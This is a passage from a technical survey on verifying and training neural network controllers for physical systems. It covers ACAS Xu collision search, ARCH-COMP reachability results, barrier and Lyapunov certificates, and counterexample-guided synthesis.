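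This result does not rule out proofs about particular controllers, and it concerns unlimited running time. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that for a class of simple plants, an algorithm can eventually find every reachable bad state. If the loop is safe, though, the search may never end. Reachability tools avoid this problem by fixing a time horizon, so their proofs do not cover what happens after it.

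### Searching backwards from a collision

Designers first computed the ACAS Xu rules by optimisation and stored them in a large table. A later proposal compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Every second, one of the networks selects an advisory for the aircraft: a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict". Which network runs depends on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values).

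Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole loop avoids collisions. Each run starts with the aircraft outside the system's range, more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, and fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The proof had to cover speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. The assumptions were generous: perfect sensors, immediate and exact responses to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

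Bak and Tran's method uses two ideas. The first, which they call state quantisation, is to round the state before it reaches the network. All states in one grid cell then get the same advisory, which the verifier can find by running the network once. The method works for a network of any size or design because the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network's layers. Rounding does change the controller slightly, since the original networks do not round.

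The second idea is to search backward from the collisions. Bak and Tran divided the colliding states into 1,267,200 pieces, using 4 divisions for position, 11 for own speed, 12 for intruder speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the altitude difference was changing. For each piece, the algorithm computes where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. It can do this exactly because the motion is linear at a fixed turn rate. It then runs the networks on every grid cell in that set and discards the cells where they would have given a different advisory. It repeats these steps from what remains, going back another second each time. If nothing remains, no run leads to that piece. If the search gets back beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete run from a legal start to a collision.

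A collision found this way might be caused only by the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks. If no collision occurred, they halved the grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this procedure ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real failure of the original one.

Verification found real failures, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft is slow and collides with the intruder even though the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, which seems worse, the intruder approaches from behind, and the networks turn the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving out of the way. A third run lasts 159 seconds and ends with an abrupt change from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the likely cause is that the angle to the intruder passes from −180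 to +180 degrees at that moment, so one of the network's inputs jumps from one end of its range to the other although the geometry has barely changed.

### Would simulation have found the same failures?

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations under the same idealised assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. They ran a hundred batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred with the altitude difference shrinking.

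A batch of 1.5 million runs produced an average of 17.07 collisions at equal altitude and 0.07 in the other case, or about seven in 150 million runs. At the lower rate, roughly 93 batches in 100 would contain no collisions. By the zero-failure bound, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision requires 3.0 / (0.07 / 1,500,000) ≈ 64 million runs, or 43 batches.

The simulations also found failures in only one part of the operating range. Nearly all involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder:

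| Speed in a failing run (feet per second) | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder | 928 (equal altitude) | 390 |
| Fastest own aircraft, equal altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest own aircraft, altitude difference shrinking | 343 | 964 |

An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 feet per second, and it was not.

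Bak and Tran did obtain one proof for a range of speeds. When they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, the search found no run that led to a collision. It checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second instead, they found a real collision at 964. Since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, the proof covers speeds at which few unmanned aircraft would fly.

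### How much the ACAS Xu case supports the argument for proofs

A widely studied controller had failures that a verifier found in a minute and that random simulation mostly missed. This is probably the best single example for the view that testing is not enough, but it supports a narrower claim than this summary suggests.

Random simulation found about 1,700 failures at equal altitude, and a tester would need only about 260,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. These failures showed that the system was unsafe, but simulation missed how far they extended. The simulations drew starting states uniformly, and Bak and Tran did not compare their method with a guided search like that of Uesato and colleagues.

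The networks came from an early prototype, as the paper's title indicates, so the result is not evidence about any version in service. The original evaluation simulated 1.5 million encounters drawn from models of real air traffic, with sensor noise, and estimated how much the system changed the risk compared with flying without it. It put the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000 and did not claim that collisions were impossible. Both results can be true, because the evaluation averaged over likely encounters while Bak and Tran searched all possible ones. They object to the average because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it, as in the tail-chase run.

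If a controller fails even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns, the fault lies in the controller rather than in sensor noise. But every idealised assumption also limits the proof. It doesn't cover an intruder that turns, and it compares positions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger circle between checks, in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that the analysis could be extended to continuous time, but they did not do this.

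Strictly speaking, the proof also covers only the rounded controller, not the original. An engineer could remove this gap by building the rounding step into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification and expect it to reduce performance only slightly.

### What current tools can prove

Research groups compare their tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round for neural controllers, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on twelve benchmark systems. None of the networks has more than a thousand units or more than five hidden layers. These are some of the results:

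| System | State variables | Time horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved it safe, in 3 to 66 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
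| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starts |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for all the starts |

At least one tool settled ten of the twelve benchmarks, either by proving the required property or by showing that it fails, so the methods do work on systems of this size. But the longest horizon over which any tool proved a benchmark in full was twenty seconds, and the sets of starting states are often tiny. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor benchmark only after its developers narrowed the set a hundredfold in each of the six dimensions in which the starting states vary.

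The two unsettled systems have only four state variables each, so dimension alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and each step can add error, as in the small system. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable while CORA's computed set exploded. Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame that benchmark's specification, which makes the permitted speed a nonlinear function of distance.

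Some results depended on how the tool modelled the control loop. On a simple pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found that it does not. Immrax models the network as updating its action continuously, while the others model it as holding each action for 0.05 seconds. The result for a vertical version of the collision-avoidance system also depended on how the pilot was modelled, because the pilot may choose among several accelerations. For one initial climb rate, the system is safe if the pilot always picks the middle value but unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst one.

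Progress from year to year is modest. The 2026 round used the same twelve benchmarks as the 2025 round, and the lists of proved, refuted and unknown cases hardly changed. The main change was speed. JuliaReach now needs 14 minutes for a double pendulum, down from 40 a year earlier. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but left several benchmarks unsettled because its over-approximation was too coarse, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

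### Why repeated checking led researchers to build the proof in

To repair the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range, which would probably mean retraining, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Either change might fix the failing runs they found. But after retraining, the search has to start again from the collisions, and it may find new failures elsewhere.

A counterexample at least gives the team something to work on. A result of "unknown" is worse, because the team can't tell whether the controller is unsafe or the over-approximation was too coarse. The developers of a docking controller could then spend months retraining a network that was already safe.

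*Verification in the Loop* (2021) calls this sequence design-then-verify and criticizes it because it "often results in many iterations" and still fails to give a guarantee. It proposes using the sets the verifier computes as feedback during training instead. Tran and Xiang also call for verification during training, which they consider essential if neural networks are to be used where safety is critical.

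Teams seldom publish abandoned attempts, so it is hard to say how often the cycle fails in practice. The ARCH-COMP results offer one direct comparison of training methods. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The benchmark includes two networks of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states at a time, so that small changes in the state would matter less. Both networks meet the specification. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove this for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the other. CROWN-Reach needed 135 seconds and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could prove it only for the network trained on sets.

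So two controllers that both do the job can differ by a factor of 180 in how hard they are to verify, and the difference comes from training. This result covers only one robot with four state variables, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support building the proof along with the controller. It also suggests a compromise, which is to train the controller to be easier to verify and leave the proof until afterwards. The easier network came without a certificate, and the tools still verified it. But training of this kind doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the double pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification and the "less robust" one satisfies its own, although the two specifications differ.

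## How can a finite proof cover unlimited running time?

Reachability tools prove safety only up to a fixed time horizon. To prove it for all time, an engineer can instead look for a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave. The set has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains every allowed starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in the set, one step of the closed loop leads to a state in the set.

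Verification researchers call such a set an inductive invariant. By induction over time, no run ever leaves it.

In the stepped version of the small loop, with the controller u = −x, the next state is 0.9x + 0.1x³ = x(0.9 + 0.1x²). If |x| ≤ 0.9, the factor in brackets is at most 0.981, so the next state is closer to zero. The set |x| ≤ 0.9 is therefore an inductive invariant, and one line of algebra covers any number of steps. The reachability calculation failed on the same loop partly because it fed the error of each step into the next. An inductive check cannot accumulate error like this because it involves only one step.

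The hard part is finding an inductive invariant. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, notes that every safe system has one, namely the set of all states its runs ever reach. But computing that set means following the runs for unlimited time, which the method is meant to avoid.

### Barrier certificates

For continuous motion, condition 3 needs a different form. A barrier certificate describes the set by a function B of the state, with B ≤ 0 inside and B > 0 outside. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) gives a strict version of the conditions:

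- B(x) ≤ 0 at every allowed starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Here B′ is the derivative along the dynamics, the rate at which B changes as the closed loop moves the state. If fᵢ(x) is the rate of change of the i-th state variable under the controller, then

B′(x) = (∂B/∂x₁)·f₁(x) + … + (∂B/∂xₙ)·fₙ(x).

Evaluating this takes one state and the equations, with no simulated run.

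To see why the conditions are enough, suppose a run from an allowed start reached an unsafe state. B would begin at or below zero and end above it, so there would be a last moment at which B was exactly zero. B would be positive after that, so it could not be falling at that moment. But the third condition requires B to be falling wherever it is zero, so no such run exists.

For the continuous loop with k = 1, B = x² − 0.81 works. Its time derivative is 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is about −0.31 at x = ±0.9, and B is at least 3.19 on the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2.

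The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) uses a stronger condition, for example that B′ is at most −γB at every state, where γ is a positive constant. Inside the set, B may rise, but only slowly near the edge. Outside, B must fall, so if a gust pushes the system out of the set, the system moves back towards it.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, and each of its conditions also concerns a single state. V must be zero at the target, and everywhere else V must be positive and V′ must be negative. Dawson and colleagues compare V to energy because a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest.

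Since V never rises, a run that starts where V ≤ c stays where V ≤ c. For any ε > 0, we can choose c > 0 so small that every state with V ≤ c lies within ε of the target, and then δ > 0 so small that every state within δ of the target has V ≤ c. A run that starts within δ of the target therefore stays within ε of it, which is the definition of stability.

V falls and cannot go below zero, so it must approach a limit. If that limit were above zero, the run would always stay at least some fixed distance from the target. As long as the set V ≤ c is bounded, V falls at no less than some minimum rate at that distance or farther, so it would eventually drop below the limit. The limit must therefore be zero, and the run converges to the target.

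In the small loop with k = 1, take V = x². Then

V′ = 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 1. For every c below 1, the set x² ≤ c is therefore a region of attraction. At |x| = 1 the derivative is zero and beyond it V rises, so the proof stops exactly where the loop stops being stable. With more state variables, the sets V ≤ c seldom have the same shape as the true region of attraction, and a certificate usually covers only part of it. It is also not enough to check V′ < 0 on a convenient box, because runs can leave the box while V falls. The proof covers only a set V ≤ c that fits inside the box.

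The same function also guarantees how fast the system converges. For |x| ≤ 0.9, V′ is at most −0.38V, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.38t). This guarantees that a run starting at x = 0.9 reaches 0.1 within 11.6 time units, although the exact solution takes only 3.0.

### When a true property is not inductive

A property can hold in every run and still fail condition 3, as |x| < 2 did for the small loop. Strengthening the property to |x| ≤ 0.9 fixed that. Another remedy is k-induction, which weakens what the proof has to show at each step. The prover assumes that the property held in k consecutive states and shows that it holds in the next one. It must also check the first k states of every run directly. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

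Suppose a system has two state variables, and each step sets the next x to 2y and the next y to x/4. Runs start with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 0.5, and the property to prove is |x| ≤ 1. Ordinary induction fails because the state x = 0, y = 3 satisfies the property but steps to x = 6. But two steps always halve x, so if |x| ≤ 1 held at the last two steps, it holds at the next one, and the proof works with k = 2. Ordinary induction would also work if |y| ≤ 0.5 were added to the property, but someone would have to find that extra condition.

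Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the rule for barrier certificates: if B has stayed at or below a threshold for k steps, it must also be at or below that threshold at the next step. This does not remove the need for strengthening. In the stepped version of the small loop, |x| < 2 fails the rule for every k, because a run that starts just above 1 can stay below 2 for any number of steps before it escapes.

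### What a failed search means

If a search finds no certificate, the system may still be safe. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) gives an example with random noise. For such systems, B must never be negative, must be at most γ at the start and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is then at most γ, because a larger probability q would require the expected value of B to rise from at most γ to at least q.

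In their example, each step halves the state and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Runs start between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe set lies between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step jumps over the unsafe set to about 1, and landing in it would take noise of nine standard deviations. A run ends when the state leaves the range from 0 to 3, which soon happens, so the system is almost certainly safe. Yet the best polynomial of degree 3 proves only a 0.6 per cent probability of safety, compared with 10.8 per cent for degree 6 and 38.9 per cent for degree 10. The system was the same each time, so the differences come from the polynomials. Oumer and colleagues suggest using several simple functions together instead of one complicated one.

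A safe loop sometimes has no certificate. Suppose the initial set of the continuous small loop is |x| ≤ 1. The loop is safe, since a state that starts at 1 stays there. But a certificate B would have to change from zero or less to positive somewhere between 1 and 2. Every state there stands still or moves outward, so B can't meet the requirement that it be falling where it crosses zero.

Ratschan's converse theorem shows that such cases are fragile. A barrier certificate must exist if the system stays safe under some small disturbance, the initial and unsafe sets do not touch, and the safe region is bounded. With |x| ≤ 0.9 the loop tolerates a steady push of up to 0.171, but with |x| ≤ 1 it tolerates none. Being unable to certify such cases seems acceptable, since nobody should fly a controller that is safe only in perfectly still air. For systems that move in steps, Alavi and colleagues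 cite a standard result that every safe system has a certificate. B does not have to be continuous there, so it can be 0 on the reachable states and 1 elsewhere.

A more practical obstacle arises when one controller has to provide both safety and stability. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) shows that if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar in the middle of a room, no Lyapunov function and barrier function can be chosen so that every safe state has an action that strictly satisfies both conditions. Intuitively, a robot behind the pillar has to pass it on the left or the right, and somewhere between the starting points that lead left and those that lead right is one from which the robot gets stuck. More training cannot fix this, so the engineer has to change the certificate's conditions or switch between controllers.

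### Why researchers turned from polynomials to networks

Mathematicians proved in the mid-1900s that every asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) points out that these theorems give little help in finding one, because they allow too broad a class of functions to search. Programs therefore search a narrower class, often polynomials.

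Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with No Polynomial Lyapunov Function*, showed that this can fail at every degree. Their system is

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

Every run converges to zero, and V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves it. But x can grow very large first. A run from x = 10, y = 10 reaches x ≈ 8,103, y = 1 after 2.3 time units, and a run from (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1). A polynomial's value grows only as a power of k at the first point but generally grows exponentially in k at the second. For large k, such a polynomial rises between the two points, so it can't replace V in the proof. The logarithm grows slowly enough to avoid this, and V falls from about 105 to 19 in the run from (10, 10).

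This result concerns the whole plane, but engineers need certificates on a bounded region, and x² + y² is a valid Lyapunov function for this system inside the unit circle. The result is therefore a weaker reason to use neural networks as certificates than it looks, though it is often cited as one. The better reason is probably the amount of computation that polynomial certificates can require. Ahmadi and Parrilo showed that the lowest-degree polynomial Lyapunov function for a stable cubic system in two variables can have arbitrarily high degree. With the twelve state variables of a quadrotor, a polynomial of degree 10 has 646,646 coefficients.

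Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that every stable homogeneous system, one in which all terms have the same degree, has a polynomial Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) refuted this with a cubic system in two variables. Liu and Fitzsimmons found the system with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro and published a machine-checked proof. The system's runs circle the origin, moving outward in some directions and inward in others, but getting closer overall. A Lyapunov function must keep falling even while a run moves outward, so its value has to depend strongly on direction. At the same distance from the origin, the function that Liu and Fitzsimmons give is about 22,000 times larger on one diagonal than on the other. No polynomial of any degree can vary in the way required.

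Their theorem also shows that no analytic function, meaning one that equals its power series near each point, can be a Lyapunov function for this system on any neighbourhood of the origin, however small. A network built from the common tanh units is analytic, so it cannot be a Lyapunov function all the way down to the target.

Ahmadi and Parrilo also proved that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard, even for cubic systems. No known method, neural or otherwise, can decide it quickly for every cubic system.

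### The same proofs for programs

Gao expects formal methods and control theory to converge, and their proof rules are already similar. *Optimization of Lyapunov Invariants in Verification of Software Systems* (Roozbehani, Megretski and Feron, 2011) treats a computer program as a dynamical system whose state is the values of its variables. One of its example programs divides whole numbers by repeated subtraction. It starts with quotient q = 0 and remainder r equal to the dividend. While r is at least the divisor, it adds 1 to q and subtracts the divisor from r. Dividing 17 by 5 takes r through 17, 12, 7 and 2, and ends with q = 3.

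A programmer shows that the answer is right by using a loop invariant, dividend = q × divisor + r. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because q × divisor rises by exactly as much as r falls. The loop invariant serves the same purpose as a barrier certificate. The programmer shows that the loop ends by using a ranking function, a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount on every pass and cannot fall forever. Here r is a ranking function if the divisor is positive. If the divisor is zero, r never falls, and q grows until it overflows.

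The ranking function r corresponds to a Lyapunov function V, except that r falls by at least 1 on each pass through the loop, so the loop stops after finitely many passes. V can fall more and more slowly, so the state of a physical system may approach its target without ever reaching it.

Roozbehani and colleagues used Lyapunov's method from control theory to prove that programs terminate and do not overflow. In the other direction, Oumer and colleagues brought k-induction from hardware and software verification to control. In *Closure Certificates*, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) also adapted a program-verification technique based on pairs of states, where the second is reachable from the first. Their version can prove more than safety, for example that a robot keeps returning to its charger.

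### Checking one step of a neural controller

With a neural controller, condition 3 involves both the network, which turns the state into an action, and the dynamics, which turn state and action into the next state. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) found in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that existing tools could check the two together only when the network was small. General-purpose solvers fail on larger networks, and network verifiers cannot express the dynamics.

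They split the check in two with an intermediate statement, called a bridge, about which actions can occur in which states. A network verifier shows that the network's actions agree with the bridge. A general solver then shows that every state-action pair the bridge allows leads back into the set.

The bridge divides the set into boxes and gives each box its own range of actions, because a list of possible actions alone would lose the link between state and action. The program starts with a single box. If the check fails, it cuts the box in half along each dimension and tries again. For the stepped small loop and the set |x| ≤ 0.9, it ends with eight boxes. The box at the upper end, from 0.7875 to 0.9, has actions between −0.9 and −0.7875, so the next state is at most 0.9 + 0.1·(0.729 − 0.7875) = 0.894. These eight boxes prove safety for any number of steps, whereas splitting only delayed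 the failure in the reachability calculation. The program can also disprove a candidate by finding a box from which every allowed action leads out of the set.

Zhou and Tripakis tested this on a point that a network steers across a square towards a goal. They proposed the same rectangle as the invariant for nine networks, each with two hidden layers. These are some of the timings:

| Units per layer | Whole check at once | Check in two parts | Result |
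|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | Inductive |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | Inductive |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.8 s | Inductive |
| 128 | over an hour | 2.2 s | Not inductive |
| 512 | over an hour | 3.0 s | Inductive |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 s | Inductive |

A second version used nine retrained networks, and each step covered an unpredictable 50 to 100 per cent of the commanded distance. The two-part check proved the rectangle inductive for all nine in at most 5.2 seconds.

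Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the first version for 50 steps. Each finished within seconds but failed to prove safety for two of the nine networks, although the rectangle proves those two safe for all time. Both tools did verify 50 steps for the network with 128 units per layer, for which the rectangle is not inductive. That network may well be safe for all time too, but proving it would need a different set.

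The speed-up is large, but the system is very simple. It has two state variables, and each step only adds a tenth of the action to the position. Halving a box along each dimension makes four boxes here, but would make 4,096 with twelve state variables. Zhou and Tripakis also had to supply the rectangle themselves, because their program finds the bridge but not the invariant.

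## How are a controller and its proof learned together?

Zhou and Tripakis could check a set of states in seconds, but they had to supply the set themselves. In Gao's formula, ∃V ∃g ∀x Φ(V, g, x), the certificate V and the controller g are both unknown, and an algorithm has to find them. The usual first step is to fix the form of both, for example as two small networks, so that a candidate pair is a list of weights.

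Training evaluates the conditions Φ at only finitely many states. A proof tool covers all states, but running it on every choice of weights would take far too long. Most methods therefore alternate between the two. The learner adjusts the weights until the conditions hold on a list of states, then the proof tool searches for a counterexample, which is added to the list. The loop ends when the proof tool proves that no counterexamples remain. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

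### One run of the loop by hand

Take the system x′ = x³ − kx and ask for a controller that brings every start with |x| ≤ 1.2 to zero. To keep the search small, fix V = x² and leave only k open. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so one condition remains:

V′ = 2x(x³ − kx) = 2x²(x² − k) < 0 whenever 0 < |x| ≤ 1.2.

The learner starts with k = 1 and the sampled states 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. V′ is negative at all three, so the learner passes k = 1 to the checker unchanged.

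| Round | Learner proposes | Checker returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 1 | x = 1.1, where V′ = +0.51 |
| 2 | k = 1.25 | x = 1.2, where V′ = +0.55 |
| 3 | k = 1.5 | No violation |

The proof in round 3 uses the bound x² ≤ 1.44, which makes the factor x² − 1.5 negative, and therefore V′ as well. The set x² ≤ 1.44 is the interval |x| ≤ 1.2, so the whole interval belongs to the region of attraction.

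At k = 1, the violation at 1.2 is more than twice as large as the one at 1.1, so a checker that returned the worst state first would have saved a round. The learner also needs to raise k by a margin beyond what each counterexample requires. The state 1.1 only requires k above 1.21, but a learner that stopped at 1.211 would get another counterexample just beyond 1.1, and the search could then approach 1.44 in tiny steps.

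### From programs to controllers

Abate traces CEGIS to a 2006 paper on program synthesis by Armando Solar-Lezama, Seshia and others. In their approach, a programmer writes a sketch, a program with some parts left blank. The learner fills in the blanks so that the program works on the inputs tried so far, and the checker searches for an input on which it fails. The unknown k in the small system is the same kind of blank, but the checker now has to reason about real numbers.

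In control, Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Sriram Sankaranarayanan used the loop to find polynomial certificates for systems with polynomial dynamics. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) describes that framework as a learner, a verifier and a demonstrator. The demonstrator provides a suitable action for a given state. The result is a control Lyapunov function, which guarantees that at every state some action makes V fall. It does not give a formula for that action, so the machine typically computes it while running by solving a small optimisation problem.

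### Neural Lyapunov Control

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, replaced the polynomial with a network and learned an explicit controller alongside it. Gao is the same Gao who later gave the talk. Their loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, measures how badly a candidate violates the Lyapunov conditions on N sampled states:

L = (1/N) · Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V′(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

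The first term is positive where V is negative, the second where V rises along the motion, and the last if V is not zero at the target. Every true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, which proves nothing. The check therefore has to do more than confirm that the loss is zero.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start the controller from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). This standard method treats the dynamics as linear near the target and computes the linear controller that best trades deviation against effort. The weights of V start at random.
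2. Reduce the loss by gradient descent, adjusting V and the controller together.
3. Ask dReal, a solver that Gao helped to develop, for a state outside a small ball around the target where V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0.
4. If the solver returns such a state, add it to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

The solver sometimes returns a state that only nearly violates the conditions. This is harmless because the learner gets an extra sample. The network for V uses tanh units because V′ has to exist at every state, and a ReLU has no derivative at zero.

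Chang and colleagues tried the method on four systems. They do not give a unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds:

| System | State variables | Samples | Iterations | Learning time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 500 | 430 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 500 | 610 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan, hovering | 6 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,455 | 51 |
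| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 458 |

They report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than LQR's. To enlarge the region, they also added a loss term that controls how fast V grows with distance from the target.

In this comparison, a larger certified region can mean a better controller or just a better proof about a similar one. The comparison with polynomial certificates is also hard to interpret. On the pendulum, the polynomial function passed the solver's full check, yet Chang and colleagues show many runs leaving its region, which cannot happen if it is a valid region of attraction. Perhaps the region extends beyond the domain the solver checked.

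### What the four proofs leave out

The controllers were almost always linear and only the certificate was a neural network, so these results are not proofs about the kind of neural controllers that reinforcement learning produces. Chang and colleagues started from LQR because they found it hard to learn good controllers from random starting values.

The check skips a fairly large ball around the target. By Chang and colleagues' formula, its radius is √ε. For the two-link robot, ε was 0.01, so the radius was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the verified domain. They regard deviations inside the ball as physically insignificant, and the conditions outside it still stop runs from escaping, but these conditions no longer prove convergence to the target. In the small system, suppose the learned controller were u = −1.5x + 0.01. Every state with |x| between 0.1 and 1.2 would pass the check, but runs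 would settle at 0.0067 instead of zero. An engineer would probably accept that error in a drone's position but should know that the proof does not rule it out.

The most serious qualification is that Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for the fan and the linked robot after learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The two systems that passed without relaxation are the ones with two state variables.

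### Learning a barrier, and a tool for many properties

Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to safety. They trained a controller network with five hidden units and a barrier certificate network with ten. Both start from random weights, so the method doesn't need an initial LQR controller. The training states form a grid, and the loss penalises every grid point where any of the three barrier conditions fails.

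If the check fails, they don't feed counterexamples back but raise the tolerances in the loss and train further, so that training aims for B′ below −0.01 near the boundary instead of just below zero. One of their systems is a car that has to follow a straight line, with its distance and angle from the line as state variables. The first pair of networks met the sampled conditions on a 256 by 256 grid but failed the check. Training with a tolerance of 0.01 fixed this. The first pair may already have been correct, because the checker approximates the network's curved activation functions with straight lines and needs some slack to prove anything.

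On five systems, learning took between 26 and 891 seconds on average. Checking took at most 15 seconds for the three systems with two state variables, but 22 and 101 minutes for the two systems with three state variables.

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents a more general tool, Fossil 2.0. The engineer chooses a property, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and Fossil assembles the matching conditions, loss and check. It returns an explicit controller rather than a control Lyapunov function. Edwards and colleagues consider neither clearly better in general, but a control Lyapunov function would require checking that a suitable action exists at every state, which would scale poorly with their solvers.

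Fossil adds two steps between the learner and the checker. A single counterexample gives the learner little information, so the tool samples random points around it and follows the gradient to a state where the violation is worse. Before each check, it rounds the candidate's coefficients, because solvers handle numbers like 10⁻⁸ poorly. The proof covers the rounded version, which is also the one the tool returns.

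Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil ten times on each of their 26 benchmarks, starting from different random weights each time. It succeeded every time on most benchmarks and half the time on the worst, and average times stayed below a minute. But the benchmarks in which Fossil had to learn a controller have only two or three state variables, and almost all of these controllers are linear.

Two of the benchmarks are identical except that one learns the controller with the certificate and the other finds a certificate for an LQR controller fixed in advance. Joint learning was faster, averaging 1.2 seconds against 4.5 for the fixed controller, but both succeeded in all ten runs. Since an LQR controller is linear and built to stabilise, this is weak evidence about how reliably finished neural controllers can be verified.

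### Reachability inside the training loop

In *Design-while-Verify*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the learner a whole reachable set rather than a counterexample, which is a single state. They want a controller that, within a fixed time, reaches a goal region without entering an unsafe one. The loss for each candidate controller depends on how far its reachable set lies from the unsafe region and from the goal.

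The reachability tool has no formula to differentiate, so Wang and colleagues estimate the slope by running the tool on slightly different controllers. In the stepped version of the small system, if x starts between 0.8 and 0.9, the computed set after one step reaches up to 0.901 with k = 0.9 and 0.885 with k = 1.1. The set moves away from |x| ≥ 2 as k grows, so the learner raises k.

The experiments compared the new method with design-then-verify on a cruise control, an oscillator and a system with three state variables. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods produced six controllers, of which the verifier proved one correct, found three unsafe and could not decide two. The verifier proved the property for all ten configurations of the new method, although in at least one case only for some of the initial states.

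This is the most direct evidence so far that training a controller together with its proof works better than checking it afterwards. However, the competing controllers were weak. One of the six reached its goal in only 3.6 per cent of simulated runs, and an engineer would have discarded it before attempting a proof. The starting sets are also small. The oscillator's is a square with sides of 0.02. The new method needed 6 to 64 iterations instead of hundreds or thousands, but each iteration involved several verifier runs. With the slower of two verifiers, the oscillator took about 9 iterations of 516 seconds each, or 77 minutes in total.

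Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, avoid the trial controllers by using CROWN, a fast but loose verifier. Its bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can optimize the bounds directly. This cut training on the oscillator from 188 seconds to 45. They found that the older method did not perform well on a wheeled robot steering past two obstacles.

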